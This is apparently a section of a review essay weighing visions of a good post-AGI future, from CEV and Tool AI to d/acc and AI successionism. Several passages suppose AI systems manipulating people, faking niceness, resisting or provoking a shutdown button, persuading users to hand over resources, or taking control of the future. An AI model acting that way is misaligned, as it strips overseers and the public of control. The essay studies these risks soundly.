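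CEV therefore doesn't describe daily life. It requires a very powerful goal-directed agent, which somebody has to build correctly before anyone builds a worse one. The programmers also have to choose whose wishes count, including whether to consult animals or minds that run on computers. Nobody could check the AI's answer. If the answer was that a wiser humanity would abolish private property, people who disagreed couldn't tell whether they lacked wisdom or the AI had made a mistake.

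In Fun Theory, a series of essays from 2009, Yudkowsky considered what would make life go well for people with far greater powers than ours. He thought a good future had to keep challenge, novelty, real effort and real stakes. An AI that solved every problem as soon as it appeared could spoil the lives it was trying to improve, much as a machine that set a keen climber down on the summit would spoil her climb. One of his suggestions was that the AI should improve the background conditions of life and otherwise not interfere. For example, it might make sure that no fall is ever fatal, but leave climbers to choose their route and deal with the weather. Such an AI would still be an extremely powerful agent, because it could change the conditions of life for everyone and stop rivals from changing them differently.

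The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes concrete utopias from sublime ones. Concrete utopias are described in detail and on a familiar human scale. One of his friends, for example, hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith's main complaint about such utopias is that they are too small. He borrows an example from Bostrom, who imagined the great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing plentiful bananas as an advantage. The apes would have been right about the bananas but would have overlooked almost everything else they stood to gain by becoming human.

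Someone who describes a sublime utopia avoids this mistake by admitting that people today can't comprehend it, much as a believer might describe heaven as union with God without saying what happens there. But a description that vague may give readers nothing to want. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), Carlsmith's favourite example, addresses this by reminding readers of the best moments they have had and asking them to imagine going much further in the same direction. This is a decent argument that life could be far better, since human brains are nowhere near the physical limits on size or speed, but an engineer couldn't build anything from it. Carlsmith would probably not mind, because he thinks people today should protect the chance of such a future and leave the design to wiser successors. He also points out that people who believed they were building paradise have often crushed whoever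 stood in the way.

### A solved world and a country of geniuses

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do in a "solved world", where technology is about as advanced as it can get and politics has turned out well. Machines do every job, but Bostrom thinks that is the shallow part of the problem, because many leisure activities would lose their practical point as well. A man who jogs for his health could take a pill instead, and a mother who reads to her son might know that a robot reads better.

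In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom argues that people would still have much to value in a "solved world", where technology can do all the practical work. They could have pleasure and rich experience, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial purposes, such as climbing a mountain on foot when there is a cable car. Some purposes also depend on other people. If a woman promised her grandmother that she would tend a grave herself, no machine can keep the promise for her. These are good answers to the fear of boredom. But because Bostrom assumes the solved world from the start, the book doesn't explain how to reach it, and its account would fit almost any AI that had brought it about.

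Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the AI much more specifically. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. These copies are agents, because each could complete tasks lasting days or weeks alone. Amodei expected them to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He thought they couldn't go much faster, because cell growth and clinical trials take time. Amdahl's law limits the value of a faster planner in a drug company for the same reason.

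Amodei's kind of future has been the most widely adopted, at least among people who run AI companies. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls it the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus and gives two main reasons why it isn't enough. First, a world where AI cures cancer and changes little else is probably unstable, because somebody will push further. Second, however rich everyone becomes, people will still compete for things that only some can have, such as high status or the house with the best view, and who holds power will remain unsettled.

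This criticism fits the slogans better than Amodei's essay, which has sections on governance and on work. He proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperate. But a country outside the coalition might well see that as a reason to race, and Amodei was much less specific about how people would earn a living once AI did everything better.

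AI executives also like to mention Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run a society of plenty and humans mostly enjoy themselves. According to the survey, these novels may have influenced ideas of a good future as much as any analysis. The Minds are goal-directed agents that are fond of people, and readers learn little about how anyone made them that way.

### Abundance and bargaining

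The survey sorts positive visions into five overlapping clusters, which a single future could combine. CEV belongs to the cluster on preference extrapolation, which also includes a decentralised approach. Each person would have an AI agent that works out what that person would want on reflection and negotiates with other people's agents. No single machine would then decide for humanity, but nothing would catch a moral mistake that everyone shared. It would also be hard to tell whether an agent was representing its owner's wishes or slowly changing them.

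Another group of proposals, including Drexler's Paretotopia, relies on growth so large that nearly everyone gains more by sharing it than by fighting over it. In an invented example, two powers each have 50 units of wealth. If they keep the peace, each will have 50,000. If one attacks, it will have all 100,000 if it wins and 50 if it loses. If the attacker values each doubling of its wealth equally, peace is worth about ten doublings and victory only one more, so attacking makes sense only if its chance of winning is above 91%. If peace only doubled each power's wealth to 100, and victory brought all 200, any chance above 50% would be enough.

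The result depends on the attacker valuing each extra unit less as it gains more. A power that valued every unit equally would attack at even odds despite the thousandfold growth. A power that mostly wanted to be the strongest might do the same, since growth can't make both sides the strongest.

Many mutually beneficial deals also fail because they are too much trouble to arrange. Suppose a man would pay $200 to hold a loud party, and each of his five neighbours would put up with it for $30. The party is worth $50 more to him than it costs them, but finding and persuading each neighbour would take $15 worth of his time, so he doesn't bother. AI agents that settled the matter for a few cents would make the deal possible. This is called Coasean bargaining, after the economist Ronald Coase. The resulting arrangements have large total gains but aren't necessarily fair. If the neighbours have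 no right to quiet, the man holds his party and pays them nothing.

A world like this needs huge numbers of AI agents working for different owners. Attacks must also take a lot of resources, so that those who cooperate don't lose everything to those who don't, and no one can be strong enough to ignore the bargaining.

### Exit rights, way stations and cosmic bargains

Abundance is supposed to make people cooperate out of self-interest. Liberal pluralists instead start from the principle that nobody, however wise, may impose their utopia on others. Their main safeguard is the right to leave. A village without electricity and a city of uploaded minds could exist in the same world, as long as the members of each were free to go.

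If a community's leaders try to keep members from leaving, an enforcer has to stop them, but nobody can leave the enforcer's own territory. States have always had this problem, but it gets worse if the leaders have superintelligent advisers and the enforcer doesn't. The survey also mentions that a community could create digital minds designed never to want to leave, no matter how badly it treated them. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to control what kinds of mind anyone may create, which would give a great deal of power to a system meant to leave people alone.

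Waypoint proposals put off choosing a final destination. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state from which society could still reach a near-best future, without having settled what that future is. The closely related "long reflection" is a period in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what to do. People with very different values could agree on both, since a Catholic and a utilitarian, for example, each have reason to fear that the other will soon decide the future for everyone.

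Life at the way station would presumably be safe, well informed and full of debate. But making humanity safe may require irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and AI, which people were supposed to reflect on first. Someone would also have to decide when the reflection was over. Advocates hope that AI with great skill in moral philosophy and forecasting could help, but they rarely say whether this adviser should be a predictor or an agent. A predictor like Bengio's might be enough for the forecasting.

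The bleakest proposals are cosmic bargains, in which humanity makes a deal with superintelligent agents that could take everything, and accepts a limited share of the universe in exchange for being left to flourish there. People might have something to offer while they still control whether to release such systems, and the AIs might keep their word to show other powerful parties that they are reliable. But people could trust the deal only if they understood an AI's mind well enough to know that it would keep its promises, in which case they could probably build an AI that cared about them. The negotiation might also consist only of the AI making an offer and people accepting it. Similarly, in Mohseni's bargaining model, people do badly once the AI no longer needs them.

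One of the survey's shorter entries is Stratified Utopia, a proposal to divide the universe according to what different values need. People who care about family, festivals and holy places mostly want Earth and the near future. People who want as much happiness as possible, anywhere, mostly want distant galaxies, because nearly all the matter is there. Each side could therefore get about 99% of what it wants. The scheme works less well on Earth itself, where followers of two religions may claim the same holy site. The usual suggestion for such cases is a lottery, but it isn't clear who would run it or make the losers accept the result.

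### The missing years

The survey's most useful finding is that positive visions tend not to explain the transition. They describe a stable world at the end and skip the years in which AI is becoming very powerful, the institutions to manage it don't yet exist, and control is still contested. In Paretotopia, for example, two rival powers have little reason to attack each other once both are rich. But during the transition, a power that expects its rival to be unassailable in five years may have a strong reason to attack now, and the survey warns of such a "last scramble".

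Disagreements about which future to aim for often come from disagreements about these years. People who expect attack to be easier than defence, or who mostly fear that terrorists will misuse AI, will accept more concentrated power, while those who mostly fear a dictator will want power spread more widely. A single wise AI also looks more attractive to people who believe there are moral truths for it to find. The author favours liberal pluralism because moving slowly only causes delay, whereas spreading the wrong values across the universe might be impossible to undo. This is a good reason to avoid permanent choices, though a permanent rule against imposing values is itself a permanent choice. The author compares the rule to a constitution that is hard but not impossible to amend.

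The survey also leaves open how the type of AI affects which visions are feasible. Most of the five clusters either need agents or are compatible with them. Only one of the shorter entries rules them out. In that vision, people continue to understand, deliberate and decide for themselves, because making decisions is part of a good human life. It calls for AI tutors and thinking aids instead of autonomous agents, even agents with good values. A few other proposals also favor AI without agents and discuss it in more detail.

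### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) is the most thorough of these proposals. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high capability. He would allow systems that lack at least one of the three. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, AlphaGo is extremely capable at one game, and a small language model is general but weak. Systems with two of the properties are riskier and need more oversight. He calls the permitted systems Tool AI. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, he warns that a tool isn't necessarily safe, since a chainsaw can cut off a leg even though, unlike a pet tiger, it has no plans of its own.

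Aguirre expects people to get nearly everything they want from such tools. Biologists, chemists and doctors would do the research with far better instruments than they have now, rather than leaving it to a server farm full of artificial geniuses. Engineers could combine several limited systems into a more general one. In a hospital, for example, one model might read scans and another search the medical literature, while ordinary software put the results side by side and a doctor chose the treatment. People would make the important decisions, and the makers of any system that acted by itself would have to guarantee limits on what it could do.

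Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a number with a reason to believe it, such as less than one chance in a million per year that the system ignores an order to stop. Engineers in other dangerous industries already have to supply such figures. He hopes mathematical proof could supply them for AI, first for small programs wrapped around a model and eventually for the model itself. At present, people can prove such things only about short programs and simple properties. Proof is still far from providing these figures for AI models; LawZero's theorem, for example, depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate.

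In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre calls for governments to limit AI, and compares these limits to those on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. They would include caps on the computing power used to train and run models, and he wants public money for security mechanisms built into the chips. He recommends an Apollo project for AI that people can control instead of a "Manhattan project" for AGI. The project would also rewrite existing software to make it provably secure. The limits need international cooperation, though he maintains that they need less than one might think, and AI development could still go beyond them if a safe method were found.

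Aguirre acknowledges that the tools would also cause problems. They could help a poisoner who could never have hired a team of chemists, so he would restrict the release of powerful models that anyone can modify. They would make fraud and impersonation easier, so he wants laws against AI that passes for a person, and records showing where pictures and claims come from. Many people would still lose their jobs over a period of years. He suggests a basic income, payments to people whose data trained the models, and public funds that own shares in AI companies and pay out dividends. To stop companies from using AI to manipulate their customers, he proposes assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to the user, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

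He concludes that decent institutions could probably manage all this as long as the tools stayed roughly as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. That condition no longer held by the summer of 2026, when agents were leading some of Anthropic's own research.

A deeper problem is that autonomy is much easier to add than the other two properties. Computing caps can limit how capable and general a model becomes, but they don't stop anyone from adding a "master" program like Tallinn's to the finished model, and millions of programmers can write such a scaffold. The gates would therefore have to regulate what people attach to models as well as the models themselves.

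Aguirre also concedes that cures would come later, which he regards as a real drawback. He answers that if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". How many people would depends on the length of the wait. About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.2 billion would die during a twenty-year wait. If AGI could have prevented half of those deaths, and tools none, the delay would mean 600 million lives lost. If the delay also cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 1%, it would save an expected 720 million of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. With these invented figures, waiting saves slightly more lives than it loses. With a cut from 5% to 1%, it would save only 320 million, fewer than it loses. Aguirre's case becomes much stronger if the tools do a lot for medicine in the meantime, or if one counts the generations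 who would never be born after a catastrophe.

On the essay's website, *We must not build AI to replace humans* announces a sequel, "Control Inversion", about why superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their makers. Governments haven't blocked the development of such systems, and the leading companies have moved steadily towards agents.

### Foresight's two scenarios

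In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technology, published two scenarios running to 2035. Its *AI Pathways* describes the first as a world that scales up Tool AI, meaning advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed progress without replacing human judgement. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing researchers and other specialists, including Joel Leibo, who helped develop the patchwork view of society, and Aguirre. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not predictions.

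Life in the Tool AI scenario looks fairly familiar. Experts still run their fields, with much better instruments. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay citizens a dividend. This could give people an income and some influence even if their labour was worth little, though poverty doesn't disappear. The dividend depends on voters or governments acquiring the shares before the current owners become too powerful to tax.

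Nearly every expert the Foresight Institute interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Foresight was consulting people to help develop the scenario and didn't draw a random sample. A commenter on the launch post contrasted this with a small poll on the EA Forum, where only one of 39 people had voted for a permanent ban on AI agents. One of the people behind the project replied that the experts, too, had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare for AGI. Tool AI would then be a kind of viatopia, and its appeal would depend on what came afterwards.

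The companion scenario describes d/acc, or decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in "My techno-optimism" (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. A vaccine that any town can produce, unlike a better missile, protects people without giving anyone power over them. In Foresight's scenario, neighbourhoods run small grids that earn money by storing electricity and can disconnect from the main grid when it fails. Local farms and seed cooperatives provide a reserve of food. Scientists combine university posts with open-source work and prediction markets.

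The same commenter liked the general approach but doubted several details. Batteries that could power a town for several days are still far too expensive, growing food under artificial light wastes energy, and most scientists would rather specialise. Poorer districts might also lack the backup systems that richer ones could afford, a risk noted in the scenario. Such objections are possible only because the scenario is so concrete, which is an advantage over the grander visions. The scenario is less definite about AI. Nothing in d/acc rules out agents, and if AI turns out to help attackers more than defenders, spreading it widely will make matters worse.

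Uptake has been modest. The launch post on the EA Forum had a score of 44 and four comments. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions about milestones in each scenario, open until 2030, and ran a $5,000 prize for the best comments until November 2025. Erkers also discussed the project on the Future of Life Institute podcast *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Aguirre leads that institute and co-founded Metaculus, so much of this attention came from people who already favoured Tool AI.

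### AI as a place

A contributor to the EA Forum has proposed a much stranger kind of AI without agents, sometimes called place AI, in which the superintelligence is a world that people enter and explore. It holds a vast collection of frozen moments from possible pasts and futures, like three-dimensional long-exposure photographs. A visitor could walk through a life she might have led, step into one of its moments, and leave if she disliked it. People make all the choices. The place can't have goals, just as a map can't, and its supporters infer that it would be safe.

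The argument is based on a definition of intelligence as the ability to solve many tasks in little time. The greatest possible intelligence would then need no time, because it would already contain every solution. A chess endgame tablebase is similar. It stores the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can look up the best move, but it has no goal of winning.

But a program had to calculate the tablebase, and the method can't extend to the full game of chess, which has something like 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, far more than any computer could store. A single street has vastly more possible histories. An actual place AI would have to generate its worlds as people explored them, and search for the ones worth visiting, so it would no longer be static. It would resemble janus's simulators, or the browsable model of the world that Byrnes suggested in 2019, and it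 could contain simulated people with goals.

Those people matter morally under the proposal's own assumption that every agent in these worlds feels real pain and pleasure. The proposal's answer is that anyone in a terrible world could escape after an infinitesimal moment, but it isn't clear how this fits with keeping every moment of every world forever. A motionless library would also be dangerous if a visitor could copy the design of a weapon from it.

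For AI outside the simulation, the proposal is to give each citizen a "change button". If enough voters pressed it, perhaps half, the system would be switched off or redesigned, and its basic utility function would favor this. This brings back the goal-directed agent that the proposal was meant to avoid. An AI that valued being changed might provoke people into pressing the button, just as one that valued staying the same might try to hide it. The proposal also includes a simpler idea, an annual day without AI on which everyone checks that society can still manage. A country could try that now, whatever kind of AI it used.

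To get there, the proposal suggests a constitution that citizens edit and vote on sentence by sentence, start-ups to build the first pieces, and an international ban on agents above some level of autonomy. Place AI therefore needs much the same restrictions as Aguirre's tools, but the proposal explains less about how to impose them. Place AI doesn't appear among the visions in the 2026 survey and seems to have remained largely one person's project.

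### A society organised around play

Another contributor to the forum, writing from Ukraine under nightly drone attacks, thinks companies and countries race to build dangerous AI because they compete for profit and power. The contributor proposes making play the aim of society instead, and defines play as any voluntary, absorbing and purposeful activity, including surgery and bridge-building. A basic income would cover everyone's needs, and people would compete or cooperate for recognition.

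A young woman who wanted to be a surgeon might enter a medical game, rise through its levels as her skill improved, and earn respect instead of a salary. Some games would forbid AI, so that people could still farm and perform surgery if the technology failed. Others would teach people to work with AI, and in "safety games" citizens would practise for an AI going wrong. Anyone could decline to play and live on the basic income as an observer.

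This is very different from Storm's wanderer, who had no score to keep. Recognition also stays scarce even when other goods are abundant. If a thousand surgeons compete for the top hundred places, nine hundred will miss out, however well they all operate. The author foresees that people might manipulate the scores and that the best players might become an entrenched elite, and suggests rotation, chance and cross-checks as remedies. The harder problem is that a country that stopped competing for profit would still have neighbours with armies, so the change might have to happen nearly everywhere at once. The author admits that the transition is uncertain.

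In this society, AI serves as assistant, opponent and arbiter. Separating these roles is meant to stop any one system from gaining too much power. Each could be filled by a tool or an agent. An arbiter that decides who deserves recognition would have great influence even if it had no goals, so choosing its rules would matter at least as much as choosing the machine. The survey covers neither this proposal nor place AI, and this proposal has no visible following.

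| Vision | Kind of AI assumed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Preference extrapolation, including CEV | One very powerful agent, or a personal agent for everyone | No way to check the extrapolation |
| Fun Theory | A powerful agent that mostly stays in the background | How to build it, and who sets the conditions |
| *Deep Utopia* | Almost any, already under control | Assumes the transition has succeeded |
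| "Machines of Loving Grace" | Millions of autonomous expert agents | Income and power once AI does the work |
| Abundance and bargaining, including Paretotopia | Many agents with different owners | A last scramble before abundance arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | Mostly unspecified | Who enforces the right to leave |
| Waypoint futures, including viatopia | Skilled advisers, tools or agents | Safety may itself need irreversible choices |
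| Cosmic bargains | Superintelligent agents with their own goals | What people could bargain with |
| Tool AI | Controllable systems without full autonomy | Autonomy is easy to add |
| d/acc | Mostly unspecified, widely spread | Defence may not keep up with attack |
| Place AI | A simulated world without goals | What computes and searches it |
| Play as society's aim | Assistant, opponent and arbiter | Leaving economic and military competition |

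## The charge that these visions lack ambition

Critics call tool AI and similar proposals unambitious for very different reasons. Some think that a civilisation which only ever used AI as a tool would lose most of the good the future could contain. Others complain that hopeful visions stop at cures for disease and cheap energy. Still others, mostly outside the effective-altruism community, object that the visions change how AI is designed but leave its owners in charge. Gwern's argument that tools are weaker than agents is a separate matter, since people could use even a very powerful tool for small purposes. Cyborgism mostly escapes the charge because it never offered a picture of a good future.

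### Could a successor be worth more than a tool?

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked when it would be reasonable to let an AI that didn't share human goals take over the universe. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI. Christiano guessed that the good done by unaligned AIs might make up for about a quarter of what people would lose by building them. He thought that further reflection could move this figure to zero or to over 90%.

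Christiano warned against confusing whether an AI can suffer, in which case people should treat it decently, with whether the universe would be good if the AI got what it wanted. People who think of AI as humanity's child tend to assume that both questions have the same answer. He thought a corporation was just as good a comparison, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. If it were also better than people at seeming human, anyone who objected to its plans would look like a monster.

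To argue that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano described a procedure in which researchers simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They test whether this civilisation is "nice", meaning that it would rather hand its own world to a simulated civilisation than run a serious risk of extinction. If it passes, they show it the real world and give it control. If every nice civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to gamble on aligning an AI. Christiano added that we might be in such a simulation ourselves, in which case being nice could get us out. He admitted that the plan was insane and far too difficult to carry out, but he meant it to show that an AI might deserve the universe without having been designed to obey anyone.

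*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023), a reply that ukc10014 wrote with the help of language models, points out that much depends on what "nice" means. When asked for a definition that most cultures would accept, GPT-4 listed qualities such as kindness, honesty and patience. ukc10014 objects that these qualities suit creatures who know they will die and need each other's help, and may not apply to other kinds of mind. A simulated civilisation might also fake niceness, and its members would probably suffer during the test.

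ukc10014 looks for a less human standard, a "view from nowhere", and tentatively suggests favouring civilisations that put off drastic steps until they are wiser. Such a civilisation would not yet settle deep space or build powerful AI that it didn't understand. Humanity would have trouble passing this test at the moment.

In an appendix, GPT-4 rewrites the essay in the voice of Golem XIV, a superintelligence invented by the novelist Stanisław Lem that lectures its makers with contempt. Golem tells the humans that their whole inquiry is about themselves, and that it is hypocritical to grade simulated beings on cooperation while controlling everything that happens to them. The second point is good, and the main essay hardly makes it. But ukc10014 had asked GPT-4 for a scornful character and given it the essay's own arguments, so the scorn isn't independent evidence that human standards are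 too narrow.

Christiano saw a good successor as a fallback in case alignment failed, but Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a successor so wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself". About 100 guests came to the "Worthy Successor" symposium he organised in San Francisco, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. His invitation said the event was not about "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

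At another of Faggella's symposiums, in New York in September 2025, former member of Congress Brad Carson said, "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us," according to Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

The case for a successor depends heavily on the size of the universe. Suppose a billion people lived on Earth for another million years, for a total of 10<sup>15</sup> years of life. A successor that spread through the galaxy might have 10<sup>25</sup>. Even if each of those years were worth only a thousandth of a human year, their total value would be ten million times greater.

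This comparison assumes that people with tools would stay at home, but they could use them to settle the galaxy themselves. It also assumes that the successor's life is worth something. If the AI has no experiences, or pursues something like PepsiCo's profits, the total value may be zero however far it spreads. With numbers this large, even a slim chance that the successor's life has value outweighs everything else, so the calculation can't help anyone decide which AI to trust.

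### Who would decide on a handover?

Jan Kulveit, an AI-safety researcher, considers successionism false and dangerous. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he mainly explains why it might spread whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think well of themselves. Successionism relieves this tension by treating the replacement of humanity as progress, which lets them see themselves as heroes. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is wrong. A similar explanation could be given for the opposite belief, since people who dread becoming obsolete have an obvious motive to think humans are irreplaceable.

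Kulveit's direct replies, in an appendix, are stronger. He observes that successionists often defend the mild claim that some handover to AI might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the default handover will be good. People could become far wiser, both individually and together, and a handover they chose after that would be very different from one that competition forced on them. He also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight. Some characters played by ChatGPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, and he doubts that anyone would want ChatGPT-4o to run the future.

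He also argues that a handover would be illegitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the world, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. This argument is decisive against a handover soon, but it would no longer apply if most people came to want one.

Joe Carlsmith thinks that wiser successors should design any utopia. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* (2025), an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, he describes the successor he has in mind as a civilisation that has grown wiser with the help of AI. The AI would be a set of tools that could make people clearer thinkers and better philosophers. On this view, tools are an ambitious goal because people would use them to work out what is worth wanting. But nothing guarantees that people would use them this way, and the same tools could help a government write better propaganda.

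Christiano had another reason to prefer an aligned AI, even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. An aligned AI leaves people free to hand over control later, whereas they can't take back control from a successor that turns out badly. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth nothing, so handing over now has an expected value of 70. People could instead use an aligned AI to find out whether the candidate is good, and build something better if it isn't. This would be worth 100 if waiting carried no risk. With a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything in the meantime, waiting is worth 90, which is still better than handing over now, but with a 40% chance it is worth only 60.

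The argument therefore depends on people being able to wait fairly safely and using the time to learn something. If both conditions hold, it defeats the demand to build a successor now. It doesn't support keeping AI as a tool forever, because a permanent ban on successors would also close off an option. Few supporters of tool AI ask for a permanent ban, and most of the experts the Foresight Institute interviewed wanted tools as an interim solution.

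### Survival times flourishing

William MacAskill's complaint is that people who care about the long-term future concentrate on surviving and give too little thought to what comes afterwards. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he argues that a humanity which survives will probably still get only a small fraction of the value it could have had. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, put this as a formula:

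expected value of the future = S × F

S, for survival, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly everything of value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it does, as a percentage of the value of the best future it could achieve. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* illustrates the formula with an S of 80% and an F of 10%.

| Case | S | F | Expected value |
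|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival made certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Flourishing made perfect | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Making survival certain gains 2 percentage points, while making flourishing perfect gains 72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as making survival certain. If S were 99% and F were 1%, perfect flourishing would gain almost 10,000 times as much as certain survival.

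*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series (MacAskill, 2025), partly explains how a world without cancer or poverty could score only 10%. It treats the value of a future as the product of many factors, so a serious failure in one lowers the value of the whole. For example, a rich, free and healthy society might still mistreat billions of conscious AIs. If ten factors matter and a society gets each 80% right, it achieves 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of the best possible value.

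This result depends mostly on multiplying the ten factors. If they were averaged with equal weight instead, the same society would achieve 80% of the best possible value. With an 80% chance of survival, making survival certain and making flourishing perfect would then each gain 16 percentage points, so MacAskill's ratio would fall from 36:1 to 1:1. The choice between multiplying and averaging depends on whether a failure in one part of life spoils the others, which is a hard moral question.

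The number of factors matters just as much. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10<sup>−20</sup> of a nearly perfect one, which would make work on flourishing astronomically more important than work on survival. A result that depends this heavily on the number of factors is a weak guide to action. The critique also objects that the factors run only from zero to one, which leaves out futures worse than nothing. If surviving futures were worth −10% on average, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −8% to −10%.

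The ratio also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. In the original example, removing a tenth of the risk to survival gains 0.2 points. Work on flourishing would gain as much by making a surviving society 0.25 points better, which is about 1/360 of the gap between 10% and 100%. If researchers know how to make AI less likely to kill everyone but have no idea how to achieve even that small improvement, they should work on survival. MacAskill and Trammell allow for this by also considering how neglected and how tractable each problem is, and conclude only that the two deserve comparable priority.

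In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a LessWrong reader doubted that anyone could separate flourishing from survival. The reader thought that solving alignment would probably bring nearly the best possible future, and that failing to solve it would kill everyone. F would then already be close to 100%. That seems too hopeful, because an AI that did exactly what a dictator wanted would be aligned with the dictator. The reader also noted that a badly aligned AI spreading through space could destroy other civilisations, a harm from neglecting survival work that the formula leaves out.

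MacAskill's argument shows that a list of cures isn't a complete goal. It gives much less guidance on which proposals would do better, and a world with safe tools and time to think might raise F more than a detailed plan for paradise.

### Leaving utopia to the machines

MacAskill also accuses the AI companies of having no plan for the society they are bringing about. They intend to build machines as capable as people, which could mean trillions of AI beings living alongside humans. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, he says the vision for how everyone would coexist ethically is "just a void".

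Ava Huang's *Beyond optimization* makes a similar complaint about Dario Amodei. Huang cites an interview in which he reportedly named eliminating cancer and growing the economy as the main good outcomes of AI, and she asks whether there is more to hope for. (His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" does say more.) She thinks technology companies have spent years maximising users and revenue at the expense of people's character. One alternative that appeals to her is Gwern's idea of an AI guardian angel, which would learn one person's personality and values and help that person become who they want to be. Her essay suggests that a vision can be ambitious without being large in scale, since a guardian angel might change how someone lives without changing medicine or energy.

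Many people also expect to let AI decide what future humans should hope for. The pseudonymous writer croissanthology, in *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, finds this cowardly. If people want a future in which humans still have courage, giving up the hardest question because it is too hard seems a bad way to start. But croissanthology also notes that human discussion has achieved little. Thinkers such as Bostrom and Robin Hanson have argued about the future for years without obviously changing one another's minds. If an AI could settle the question, later generations might find it absurd that people worried about the dignity of leaving it to AI.

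The objection is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A woman who asks a model to find the weak points in her idea of a good life is using it as a tool for her own thinking. If she asks it what to want and accepts the answer, she can't tell whether the answer suits her or merely sounds wise. Carlsmith's proposal depends on people using AI to test their own ideas without sliding into letting it choose for them.

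In 2021, Holden Karnofsky offered a different explanation for the shortage of grand visions. He argued that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull because nobody in them faces conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because readers are attached to the life they know. A specific description, such as everyone singing together each evening, may put off readers who dislike singing, while a vague one, such as everyone doing as they please, gives them nothing to picture. A future that would be wonderful to live in could therefore still be unappealing to read about.

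This is a good defence of writers who stop at curing cancer, a goal that almost everybody shares and can imagine. But it doesn't excuse companies from thinking about how people would earn a living or how to treat conscious AIs. Those questions are about rules and rights, and people can answer them without describing what life in a utopia would be like.

MacAskill doesn't want people to choose a utopia now. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argued that nobody knows enough about the best future to aim directly at it, and that locking in today's best guess would also lock in its mistakes. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* (Brobin, 2026), he also claims that the best future is a very narrow target. These positions fit together awkwardly, since people rarely hit a narrow target without aiming at it. With his idea of viatopia, he tries to resolve the difficulty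 by directing ambition toward better ways of deciding.

### Who owns the machine

Suppose a drug company uses the kind of AI tool Karnofsky wanted in 2012 to find a treatment for cancer. The treatment costs a tenth as much to develop as older ones, and the company charges the old price. The tool is safe and the treatment works, but most of the benefit goes to shareholders. Morozov had a similar objection to Winograd's Coordinator.

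Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, brings a broad version of this charge against effective altruism and the study of existential risk. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) argues that both favour continued technological progress and pay too little attention to the political and economic forces that direct it. Grba thinks they write as if human interests were compatible and engineers could turn them into rules, although a landlord and a tenant may want opposite things. He also sees warnings about AI as convenient for large companies, which can say that AGI is terribly dangerous and that only firms with strong internal controls like theirs should have a licence to build it.

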